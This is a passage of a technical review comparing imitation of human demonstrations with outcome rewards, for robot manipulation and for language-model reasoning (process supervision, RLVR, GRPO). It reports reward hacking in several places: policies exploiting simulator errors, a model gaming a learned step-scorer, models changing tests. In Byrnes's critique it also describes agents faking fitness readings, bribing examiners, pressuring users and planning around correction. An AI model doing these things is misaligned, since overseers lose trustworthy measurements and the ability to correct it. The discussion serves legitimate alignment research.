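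$L$ determines how much rotation matters compared with position. If $L$ is 10 cm, an object that is 2 cm out of place has $d = 6$ cm, because all three points are 2 cm off. An object in the right place but turned by about 17° around one axis also has $d = 6$ cm. If $L$ is 20 cm, a turn of about 9° gives the same $d$. Lum and colleagues used the same $L$ for every task and changed the points only for objects with rotational symmetry.

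This description of the effect includes the object's whole path and its timing, so the robot has to keep to the person's pace. It doesn't specify how the robot should hold the object. The only information the researchers used about the person's hand was its pose shortly before the object began to move. They converted this into a pose for the robot's hand and started each practice attempt close to it. During training, they also varied properties such as friction and pushed the object at random so that the policy would cope with errors in the simulation.

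They then ran the policies, without further training, on a real robot arm with a four-fingered hand much larger than a person's. They tested seven tasks, such as pouring from a pitcher and tipping a box up against a wall, ten times each. The table shows how far Human2Sim2Robot's average success rate exceeded those of three methods that copy the person's movements.

| Method | What it does | Human2Sim2Robot's lead |
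|---|---|---|
| Replay | converts the person's hand poses into robot joint angles and plays them back | 67 points |
| Object-aware replay | also shifts the movement to match where the object starts | 55 points |
| Behavioural cloning | trains a policy on 30 object-aware replays with different starting positions | 68 points |

With 70 trials for each method, even the smallest lead is about 38 extra successes, far too many to be luck. But the methods differ in several ways at once. Lum and colleagues attribute the failures of object-aware replay to errors in estimating the human hand's pose, differences between the human and robot hands, and the replay's inability to react when something went wrong. The cloned policy could react, but its training data contained the same errors. The results therefore show that copying roughly estimated human movements onto this robot hand works badly, but not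 how the method would compare with copying good demonstrations recorded on the robot itself.

### The plate that the robot could not pick up

Lum and colleagues also tested how much of the object's path the reward needs. In the hardest task, the robot has to put a plate that is lying flat on the table into a dish rack. The plate is too large for the robot to grasp from above. The person in the video pushed it against a wall, tipped it up, lifted it and put it in the rack.

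The researchers trained the robot in simulation with four versions of the reward:

- With a reward for the final pose alone, the robot tried to move the plate straight to the rack. It could not pick up the plate and never learned to use the wall.
- With a reward for following a direct path between the first and last poses, it got stuck in the same way.
- With a series of waypoints from the real path, it learned the task, but slowly and with jerky movements, because the target jumped from one waypoint to the next.
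- With the full path, it learned fastest and reached the highest reward.

The final pose was a reasonable statement of what the person wanted, since a robot that put the plate in the rack would have received more reward than one that kept fumbling with it on the table. But the robot didn't discover this, because using the wall meant spending a long time in positions that brought little reward, and it stopped trying them before it reached the part that brought more. Rewarding the robot for each part of the person's detour solved this search problem.

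The detour becomes part of the goal, as with the path around the glass of water, so this reward would penalise a robot with suction cups for lifting the plate straight off the table. Designers could avoid this by training with the full path first and then rewarding only the final pose, though Lum and colleagues did not test that.

Copying more of the person's hand movements did not help. When the researchers added a reward for keeping the robot's fingertips close to the person's throughout the task, the robot learned more slowly and did not end up substantially better. When they replayed the person's converted movements and let the robot learn only corrections, it did much worse. The starting pose did matter. Robots learned badly if they began with the hand far from the plate or open above it.

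The successful robot used the wall as the person had, but with different fingers. The person lifted the plate with the little and ring fingers before grasping it, while the robot tipped it up with its ring finger and gripped it between its middle and index fingers. These comparisons come from three simulated training runs per version on one task, so they are better evidence about tasks that require a detour than about tasks in general.

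Some policies succeeded in simulation by exploiting its errors. For example, the simulated friction of the table and other fixed objects was slightly wrong, and some policies learned movements that worked only with that friction. A reward based on the object's path does not penalize such movements, because the simulated object does follow the path. Replaying a human movement involves no training that could exploit these errors, although it usually failed for other reasons.

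### Practising first and copying afterwards

*X-SIM* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) also rewards a simulated robot for moving objects as a person did, but the robot gets its next target pose only when it has reached the current one, so it can work at its own pace. The robot also earns a reward for approaching the object, which replaces the hand pose that Human2Sim2Robot takes from the video.

The trained policy then demonstrates the task many times in a realistic simulation with varied lighting, camera positions and starting positions, and the researchers keep only the successful attempts. A second policy learns by behavioural cloning to produce the same actions from camera images alone. The mismatch between person and robot no longer matters, because the second policy copies the actions of a demonstrator with the same body. But it has less information than its demonstrator, which is given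 the exact position of every object.

Dan and colleagues tested this on five real tasks with ten trials each. They measured task progress, which gives partial credit for stages such as reaching the object and grasping it, and found an average improvement of 30% over the alternatives. One alternative moved the robot's gripper along the path of the person's hand, relative to the object. It worked well in kitchen tasks where people and the robot move in similar ways, but failed in tabletop tasks where the robot could not follow the human movement. This is fairly direct evidence that whether copying works depends on how similar the two bodies are for a particular task.

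Another test compared X-Sim with copying demonstrations recorded on the robot itself. People showed how to put down a mustard bottle, either with their hands or by operating the robot remotely. X-Sim succeeded 90% of the time with one minute of human video, while copying succeeded 70% of the time with ten minutes of remote operation. Each human video took 20 seconds to record and each robot demonstration took 60, so the comparison was between about three videos and ten demonstrations. The one minute excludes the time spent scanning the scene and training in simulation, so the result shows that X-Sim reduced demonstration time, but not that it reduced total time.

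### Copying people's hands directly

So far the evidence favours reproducing the objects' movements. The strongest evidence for copying the person comes from *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, December 2025), a study by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The team trained a robot directly on people's hand movements, with no simulator and no reward.

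The researchers started with $\pi_{0.5}$, a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. In an earlier stage called *pretraining*, it had learned from demonstrations by many robots in many places. They then trained it on an equal mixture of human videos and robot demonstrations. The robot demonstrations covered similar tasks, but only the human videos showed the situation used in the test.

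| Task | What only the human videos showed | Score without human videos | Score with human videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | the home used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | the home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | new objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | sorting them by colour into two cartons | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are success rates, and the other two reflect how many objects ended up in the right place. These results required only 14 hours of human video. On the egg and dresser tasks, the videos were nearly as useful as a comparable amount of data from the target robot. On the table-clearing task, the target robot's own data was clearly better, and human video helped in roughly the same way as data from a different robot.

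The benefit of the human videos depended on pretraining. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that had seen different fractions of the variety in the robot data. Models with no robot pretraining, or with a quarter of the variety, gained nothing from the videos. On the dresser task, even models with half the variety didn't gain, and the videos may have done some harm. Models with three quarters or more showed clear gains, which were largest when pretraining also included other kinds of robot.

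The researchers think that varied pretraining teaches the model to represent human and robot movements in the same way. Without it, the model's internal representations of human and robot data formed separate clusters. These clusters overlapped more as the variety grew. The overlap and the benefit rose together, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since more varied pretraining could increase both for other reasons.

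Kareer and colleagues say that their method involves no explicit alignment between people and robots. They mean that the training treats a person as one more robot, without a special objective to bring the two together. But they did a good deal of matching by hand when they prepared the data:

- They combined points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger into a single "end-effector" pose that corresponds to the pose of the robot's gripper.
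- They recorded movements relative to the hand's current pose, as they did for the robot, and used the motion of a head-mounted camera in place of the motion of the robot's base.
- They left out the opening and closing of the hand, because it is hard to measure on video. The model learned when to grip from robot data only.
- They wrote text labels for the short steps in each task, as in the robot data.
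- They put small cameras on people's wrists to imitate the robot's wrist cameras, which helped on two of the four tasks.

The people also repeated each task in separate episodes and kept their hands in view, much as a robot operator would.

The method matches only quantities that people and robots have in common. A person's hand and a robot's gripper can both travel to a carton, so the gripper can follow the hand's path. Fingers are much harder to match, and the method ignores them. The robot is still copying actions, but in a simplified form that the designers chose because both bodies could perform it.

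The tasks also suit this approach. The robot could already pick up eggs and place them in cartons, and it learned from people which carton to use. Still, the human videos changed more than its written plan. The researchers used no separate planning stage in the egg and table tasks, so the videos must have improved the movements themselves. In the two tidying tasks, the robot did best when the videos helped to train both its choice of steps and its movements. But none of the four tasks, unlike the plate, required the robot to find a new way to handle an object because its hand was the wrong shape.

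### Matching actions by their effects

Two further methods from 2026 let the learner use human movements without assuming that the same movement has the same effect. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-World Model for Human-Video-to-Robot Transfer*, train a model to predict what an action will do to the objects. It converts human and robot movements into a common code $u$, and the predicted effect of $u$ in state $s$ is

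$$\delta(s, u) = Q\big(D(s, u)\big) - Q(s),$$

where $D$ predicts the next state and $Q$ reads off how the objects are arranged. A human movement and a robot movement count as equivalent in a given state if their predicted effects are nearly the same, however different they look. This puts an effect metric inside the learner's definition of an action.

The model learns from 1,119 pairs of recordings in which a person and a robot do the same task at their own speeds. At matching moments, training swaps the human code for the robot code and penalises any difference in the predicted effect. A model could avoid this penalty by ignoring actions, since it would then predict the same effect for both. So a second penalty applies unless the model predicts clearly worse when given a robot action that had a different effect in a similar situation.

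Li and colleagues tested each penalty separately. They ran the human and robot actions from identical simulated states to check whether the actions really had the same effect and whether the model could distinguish actions with different effects.

| Training includes | Same effect reproduced | Different effects told apart | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither penalty | 41.2% | 12.5% | 39.4% |
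| Swap penalty only | 78.6% | 15.3% | 51.7% |
| Sensitivity penalty only | 46.8% | 71.2% | 47.5% |
| Both | 81.4% | 74.6% | 64.2% |

Given a new human video, the robot plans a few steps ahead, choosing actions that should move the objects as the person did. It carries out the first action, then plans again. It judges its place in the video by how far the objects have progressed. When the researchers added pauses to the videos, the robot completed 60.9% of the tasks, while a version that used elapsed time instead completed 40.1%.

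Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, pair videos in which different people do the same task with similar movements, so they don't need matching human and robot recordings. They train a model to predict what the second person will do and what will happen, given the first person's video and hand movements and the starting image from the second person's video. The rooms and camera angles may also differ, so memorising the first video's appearance doesn't help. After this pretraining, which they call WATCH, they train the model on robot demonstrations.

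The main test of WATCH gave a simulated humanoid robot a human demonstration of each task. WATCH raised the average success rate from 40.9% to 68.3% with one underlying model, and from 59.8% to 77.7% with another that had already learned from human and robot actions. The largest gains came in surroundings the robot had not seen in training.

How the videos were paired made a large difference, and the pairs had to match in movement as well as in task. With the first model, training on the same human videos one at a time gave 51.2%, while pairing videos of the same task at random gave only 38.8%, slightly worse than no human pretraining. Predicting actions and images together worked better than predicting either alone, although on a test with a different robot the advantage over images alone was less than one point.

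Park and colleagues then played the human demonstrations at double speed, which was too fast for the robot to copy exactly. The robot could still use them. Its success rate was 54.1% with WATCH, compared with 30.7% without human pretraining and 30.3% with videos used one at a time. The methods ranked similarly on a real humanoid. For example, when a video showed the task done with the other hand, the robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with WATCH and 3 of 10 without human pretraining.

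A simpler way to share actions is to describe them in words. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IGRD*, label human and robot movements with eight basic terms, such as "move left" and "grasp", to help a model separate movement from background. The model also learns a more detailed code for the movement that the words leave out. On four real tasks involving directions and positions, adding human videos to the robot data raised the success rate from 73.8% to 85.0%. The same data raised the success rate of a rival method, UniVLA, from 60% to 65%. Each version had 80 trials, so the gains were about nine and four extra successes, which is weak evidence that human video helped their method more than UniVLA. The gap between the methods over all 12 tasks is more convincing, at 82.1% for theirs and 70.4% for UniVLA.

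### Comparing the methods

It would be a mistake to rank these methods by their headline numbers, because the studies differ in almost everything that affects the score.

| Study | What the robot takes from people | Robot demonstrations used | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and colleagues | one object's path and one hand pose | none | success on 7 real tasks |
| Dan and colleagues | the objects' paths | none | partial progress on 5 real tasks |
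| Kareer and colleagues | hand paths and step labels | a very large and varied set, plus similar tasks | success or objects placed on 4 real tasks |
| Li and colleagues | objects' paths and hand movements | paired with human recordings | success on 30 simulated tasks |
| Park and colleagues | hand movements and their visible results | a smaller set, after human pretraining | success of a simulated humanoid |
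| Xia and colleagues | basic movements in words and a learned code | before and after sharing with human data | success on 12 real tasks |

The studies also had different goals. Lum and colleagues tested whether a robot could acquire a skill from one video, with no robot demonstrations. Kareer and colleagues tested whether a robot with many skills could learn to apply them in a new setting. The first is a much harder test of learning across different bodies, while the second is closer to how a company would use a general-purpose robot.

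Direct comparisons on the same tasks are scarce. Dan and colleagues ran Human2Sim2Robot on one of their own tasks, arranging letters, where it made 43.3% average progress, compared with 83.3% for X-Sim. But that test mainly compared the robots' inputs, so it gives no reason to prefer either reward. Human2Sim2Robot has to track the object's exact pose while it works, and small tracking errors hurt its performance, while X-Sim uses camera images.

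Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing every method on the same 30 simulated tasks with 120 new human videos and 36 attempts per video.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Converting hand poses directly into robot movements | 8.3% |
| Behavioural cloning, given the human video | 20.6% |
| Planning towards the final state only | 24.7% |
| UniSkill, the best method from another group | 41.9% |
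| The same planner, trained without matching human and robot actions | 45.8% |
| The full Co-World Model | 64.2% |

The full method completed 50 of 75 trials on one real robot and 46 of 75 on another, while converting hand poses completed 7 and 5. The most common cause of failure was a slipped or missed grasp, and grasping is where the robots' hands differ most from a person's.

The planner that aimed only for the final state is the most useful case for the choice between outcomes and actions. It used the same trained model as the full method, and its actions had the intended effect about as often (79.4% of tests against 81.4%), but it had no route to follow and completed fewer than half as many tasks. The final pose also failed as a guide in the plate experiment. However, this planner looks only a few steps ahead, so it depends on the route more than one that could plan the whole task would.

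Behavioural cloning did badly in this comparison, but it had only the same limited robot data as the other methods. It lacked the varied pretraining that made copying work for Kareer and colleagues, whose models also gained nothing from human videos without it. None of these studies compares the two approaches with the strongest results, copying with a broadly pretrained model and training with a reward for the objects' path, on the same tasks.

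For now, the choice depends mostly on the data and tools the designers have. Rewarding the robot for moving objects along the demonstrated path requires no robot demonstrations, and it lets the robot find a grip that suits its own hand. But both systems that use such a reward need rigid objects, scans of those objects and a good simulator. Copying hand paths doesn't require a simulator or a way to track objects, but it does require a very large amount of robot data and a robot that can do roughly what the person does.

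The plate task would be a good way to compare the two approaches. A person's hand path includes the push towards the wall, so a model that copied it could learn the detour without any reward. But most of the difficulty is in tipping and holding the plate with the fingers, and Kareer and colleagues left out those movements.

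## Rewarding answers and rewarding reasoning steps in language models

None of the robot studies compared the best version of copying with the best version of rewarding outcomes. Researchers who train language models have come closer to this comparison because their experiments are easier to control. A model's actions are the lines of text it writes, which people can read, and in mathematics a program can check the final answer. Researchers can train one model to copy people's solutions, reward a second for steps that a judge approves, and reward a third only for right answers, all on the same problems.

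### The argument for judging steps

In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for judging an AI's steps instead of its results, partly because results often come too late to learn from. They wanted AI to help with tasks such as predicting the effects of a policy or a vaccine over decades, which is too long to wait for feedback. People already trust some work without having seen results from similar work. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them can look for relevant studies, discard those with serious flaws and combine the rest. A person can demonstrate or judge each step now, even if the effect on health takes years to appear.

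The other reason is to avoid using an outcome measure that a system could game. A user's rating, for example, records whether a result seems good, which can differ from whether it is good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that sufficiently capable systems would eventually find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also worried that outcome-based training would prevail anyway, and thought that a system was much more likely to get stuck with it than with process-based training. Developers can almost always improve the overall score of a system made of separate parts by adjusting all the parts together. The parts then stop doing their intended jobs, and nobody can understand them individually. Computer vision and language processing had both moved from structured systems to networks trained end to end. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that either approach could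 still prevail, and hoped that better process-based systems would reduce the pressure to switch to outcome-based training.

### A comparison on school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison in the same year, using a model with 70 billion parameters and a set of school word problems called GSM8K. They trained one version of the model to copy worked solutions that people had written. They gave another version only five worked examples and otherwise trained it using final answers. This version wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer, then repeated the process.

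The researchers measured the *final-answer error*, which is the share of problems a model gets wrong, and the *trace error*, which is the share of its correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. Each model again wrote 96 solutions for each test problem, and the researchers took either the most common answer or the one favoured by a reward model.

| How the model learned | How the researchers chose its answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
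|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying human solutions | outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Scores from an outcome-trained reward model | the same reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Copying, then scores from a process-trained reward model | the same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

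Copying and rewarding answers led to nearly the same final-answer error, but rewarding answers required people to supply only a few tokens per problem instead of hundreds. However, training directly on right answers left more faulty reasoning, with a trace error of 12.4% at best, compared with 3.8% for training on step scores. Some of the faults were minor. One solution correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the right total for two days.

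The trace error rates are rough estimates because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% rate would fall to 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake, and rise to 22.8% if one was enough. The 12.4% rate also applies only to models that had not first copied people. A model that copied human solutions and then trained on right answers had a trace error rate of 3.7% when the outcome-trained reward model chose its answers, so training on answers did little harm to reasoning the model had already learned from people.

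Sound reasoning also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the researchers let the models decline to answer the 30% of problems where the reward model was least confident, the final-answer error of a model that had copied people fell fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The error of the model trained on right answers fell only threefold.

### Why an answer-trained judge checks the steps

Rewarding the language model with scores from a reward model, rather than for right answers, reduced the trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. This is surprising because the reward model had also learned only from final answers. Yet its predictions agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, compared with only 77% for labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on.

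Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking the steps was easier to learn than solving the problem. A reward model that has to predict from the first few lines whether a solution will end correctly could solve the whole problem itself and compare, or it could look for a mistake in the lines so far. Looking for a mistake takes less work and gives nearly as good a prediction. A language model trained on the reward model's scores therefore gets something close to feedback on its steps.

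This shortcut works only where wrong steps usually spoil the result, as they do in arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues warn that in other tasks bad behaviour may improve the result, for example when manipulating users makes them report more satisfaction. A reward model trained on those reports could learn to score manipulation highly.

On harder problems, step labels improved the answers as well as the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models on identical sets of solutions to competition problems, changing only the labels. A large reward model judged each step or the whole solution, or the final answer was checked. Step labels worked best with every amount of data. Checking the final answer worked worst, partly because it rewards solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The researchers thought their dataset probably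 exaggerated that weakness, and considered whole-solution judgements the fairer comparison. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from step labels at about 8%, and notes that collecting the human labels took a lot of work.

### Training on checked answers

Despite these results, from 2025 most developers rewarded answers rather than steps. In this method, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program compares the model's answer with a known one, or runs the model's code, and the result is the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach widely known.

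DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and the program gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Each answer's *advantage* measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma(r)},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma(r)$ is its standard deviation. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

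DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without any worked solutions from people, using only rules that checked the answer and its format. It reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed several languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning and trained the model on them before rewarding answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language and trained the model on about 800,000 examples, including the best of its own solutions. A final round of reinforcement learning also used learned scores for human preferences. R1's training therefore combined copying, rewards for checked answers and human judgement.

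Checked answers became popular mainly because they are cheap and hard to fake. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that labels for answers cost far less than labels for steps and are easy to produce in large numbers. No expert has to understand the solution, and the model can use a method that no person would have demonstrated. A wrong answer also fails the check however convincing it sounds, although a model may be able to cheat on a programming task by changing the tests.

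Stuhlmüller and Byun were therefore right that there would be pressure toward rewarding outcomes. Their objection about gaming applies less to mathematics, where the measure is unusually hard to game, than to the forecasts and policies they had in mind.

### When the answer gives too little information

GRPO learns nothing from the rewards when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, this happens with probability

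$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With groups of eight attempts, a problem that the model solves 30% of the time gives no signal in about 6% of groups, while one that it solves 2% of the time gives no signal in about 85%. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters failed every attempt at 79.2% of the problems in one difficult dataset before training, and at 77.5% after one pass through the data. The robot that never learned to push the plate against the wall had much the same trouble.

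Even when some answers are right, the reward doesn't show which steps made them right. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses this problem for factories as well as for language models. When a product fails its final inspection, a manager wants to know which of many earlier stages caused the fault. Each later stage blurs the difference between a good early step and a bad one, and only a share $\eta$ of the signal survives. After $H-t$ further stages, the signal from stage $t$ has shrunk to about $\eta^{H-t}$. In Emadi's simplified example, final results are enough to judge steps up to about

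$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

stages from the end, where $n$ is the number of finished products and $\Delta^2$ is the initial strength of the signal. With 10,000 products, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$, that is 47 stages. Ten times as many products would add only 14.

Writing many solutions to the same problem doesn't help much, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.1, any number of solutions provides at most as much information as ten independent ones. Emadi concludes that long processes need intermediate checks, spaced evenly if every stage degrades the signal equally. These checks serve the same purpose as the waypoints that helped the robot with the plate.

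*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* (2025), by Jia and colleagues, is more favourable to rewarding final results. According to Emadi, it proves that under standard assumptions, learning from final results needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps. The proof requires training data that covers the relevant behaviour reasonably well. Emadi's long chains violate this assumption because the number of possible paths grows too quickly with length. Both findings can therefore be true, and the practical question is how fast the signal fades in a given model.

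### Checked steps and learned step scores

Two comparisons from 2026 seem to disagree about whether step rewards help. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Their program rewarded a step if its calculation matched one in the dataset's worked solution, and they mixed this reward in different proportions with a reward for the final answer. They measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and had the reasoning examined on 45.

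| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | not given |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | not given |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding steps alone produced about ten percentage points more right answers than rewarding answers alone. The paper's table contradicts the claim in its abstract that step rewards also led to sounder reasoning. The model rewarded only for steps wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves, probably because it could earn credit for each correct calculation even if the solution as a whole didn't make sense. Adding a small reward for the answer seems to have corrected this, though the sample was only 45 problems.

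This step reward is also close to copying, because a correct solution that took a different route would match fewer of the expected calculations and get a lower reward. That may be a good tradeoff for a very small model that rarely reaches the answer on its own, but a bad one for a model that can find better routes.

Agrawal and colleagues instead tested step scores from a learned reward model. First, they used the product of all the step scores in a solution as the only reward. They also tested their own method, VeriGate, which rewards right answers as usual and uses the step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. These are the average accuracies over six mathematics tests.

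| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Learned step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Checked answers, with step scores if all fail | 27.8% | 43.6% |

The smaller model got much worse when it trained only on step scores from a learned reward model. In a separate test on hard problems, the step scores rose quickly while the share of right answers barely changed. The models had learned to write in neatly numbered steps, which the reward model scored highly even when the mathematics was wrong. Another reward model, not used in training, gave these solutions an average score of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the one used in training. So the second argument for judging steps, that there is no measure to game, fails when a learned model judges them.

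VeriGate's gains are modest. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% and 12% for the two models, which correspond to improvements of 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points in the table. For the larger model, more than two thirds of the 12% comes from one test with 30 problems, on which the model solved three instead of two. The evidence that restricted step scores help is much weaker than the evidence that unrestricted ones do harm.

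Palandye and colleagues checked the reasoning steps with a program, while Agrawal and colleagues used a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that a learned judge brings back the weakness that checking answers had removed, while a program does not. A program can check steps only where somebody has specified what a correct step looks like, which is easy for school arithmetic and hard for most other work.

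Learned judges are becoming more accurate and need less human labeling. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked a model to read a solution, think about it, label each step as right or wrong, and then predict whether the final answer was right. They rewarded only the last prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 85.2 out of 100 at finding the first wrong step, up from 60.3. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on human step labels scored 56.5.

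Their explanation extends the one that Uesato and colleagues gave. Let $Y$ be the correct labels for the steps, $D$ whether the solution is right, $Z$ the model's written thoughts, and $R$ what the model can tell before it starts thinking. They prove that

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is how much the thoughts reveal about the steps. It must be large if the solution is hard to judge at a glance (the first term on the right), the model's predictions are rarely wrong (the second, where $P_e$ is its error rate), and knowing which steps are right nearly determines whether the solution is right (the third). The last condition holds less well for AI agents that search the web or use tools, because an agent can recover from a bad step or fail after a series of good ones. On such tasks, the same model's accuracy at finding the first wrong step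 rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

Recovery also causes trouble for the labels themselves. Uesato and colleagues marked every line after the first major mistake as incorrect, but newer models often notice a mistake and correct it. Gan and colleagues therefore estimate two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that it breaks a sound argument, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the argument is sound after step $t$ is

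$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

If a doubtful step lowers this probability to 0.4, and the next step has $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it rises to 0.68. Because the last value depends on all the earlier ones, the researchers can train the judge on a few expensive step labels and many cheap answer labels at once. Models trained by reinforcement learning with this judge did 2.1% better on average than models trained with a widely used alternative.

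### Whether answer training adds new abilities

A reward for right answers can reinforce only answers that the model already sometimes writes. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that the reward does little else. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with this reward did better than their *base models* (the same models before this training) on one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts.

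Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, and training produces a model that always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2 on average and the trained model solves 60. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 and the trained model still solves 60. The trained model is far more useful, but it has not learned to solve anything new, and it can no longer solve 40 problems that the base model occasionally solved.

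One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts may reach some right answers by luck. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also valid. By that measure, rewarding answers did improve reasoning. Other studies found new abilities under particular conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems so that the researchers knew what the models had already seen. Reinforcement learning added abilities when the earlier training had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose programming problems that a base model never solved in many attempts. The model learned to solve them after an initial stage of training that rewarded partial success.

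So the finding by Yue and colleagues describes what common training methods did in early 2025, not a limit on what outcome rewards can do. The later results fit the arithmetic of GRPO, under which a model learns most from problems it sometimes solves. For problems it never solves, designers have to provide easier versions or partial credit.

### Human judgement as a limit

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, make a broader case for outcomes in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). In most training that uses human feedback, an expert judges an action before anyone knows its consequences. Silver and Sutton call this *human prejudgement* and argue that it puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the AI can't discover a strategy better than those the expert appreciates. To go further, they argue,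 the AI needs *grounded rewards*, which come from what happens in the world.

Game-playing programs support Uesato and colleagues' argument. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and shogi from the results of its own games, without human examples. Uesato and colleagues give computer chip design as another case. A designer can reward a layout for its measured area and power consumption, whereas judging each placement would require detailed expertise and might rule out good layouts that look strange.

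Copying limits a learner more than being judged does, since a judge may recognise a good step that nobody could have demonstrated. The limit set by judging can also rise, as Uesato and colleagues suggest that people could judge more difficult steps with help from AI systems, better tools or training. Calling this limit "impenetrable" is therefore too strong, but a judge who rejects everything unfamiliar will certainly hold the learner back.

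Silver and Sutton recognise that a single measure such as profit would not make an AI do what its users want. They propose a neural network that chooses and combines measures to suit each user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for someone learning Spanish. The reward would then change over time according to how satisfied the user was.

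The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that agents trained in this way could become extremely capable, but argues that this is why the plan fails. A capable agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a machine that shakes it, or raise the exam result by bribing the examiner. Letting the user adjust the reward doesn't help if every available combination of measures leads to dangerous behavior when an agent pursues it hard enough. User feedback doesn't solve this either, because the agent could pressure the user into giving favorable feedback.

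Developers normally deal with such behaviour by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it. Shorter-term rewards would reduce the danger but give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton aim for strategies that people can't understand, which other DeepMind researchers, who developed a method called MONA, treat as a hazard.

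Silver said in an interview that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs much more research. Byrnes limits his argument to future agents that learn mainly from experience. He thinks that present language models get most of their behaviour from human writing, and so are usually as friendly as they seem. His objection is weak against a model that earns its reward by matching an answer key, but strong against an agent that can affect the people and instruments that measure its success. Silver and Sutton want to build that kind of agent, and they don't explain in their sketch how to keep the measurements reliable.

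### Which tasks suit which reward

Uesato and colleagues propose a general rule: reward outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and otherwise reward the process. The answer key for a school problem is reliable, but it is complete only for someone who needs just the number. A pupil also needs a correct explanation, and someone who asks a factual question may need to see the sources before relying on the answer. The rule also explains why a fitness tracker's reading is a poor target for a powerful agent. The reading is an incomplete measure, and it becomes unreliable once the agent can shake the tracker.

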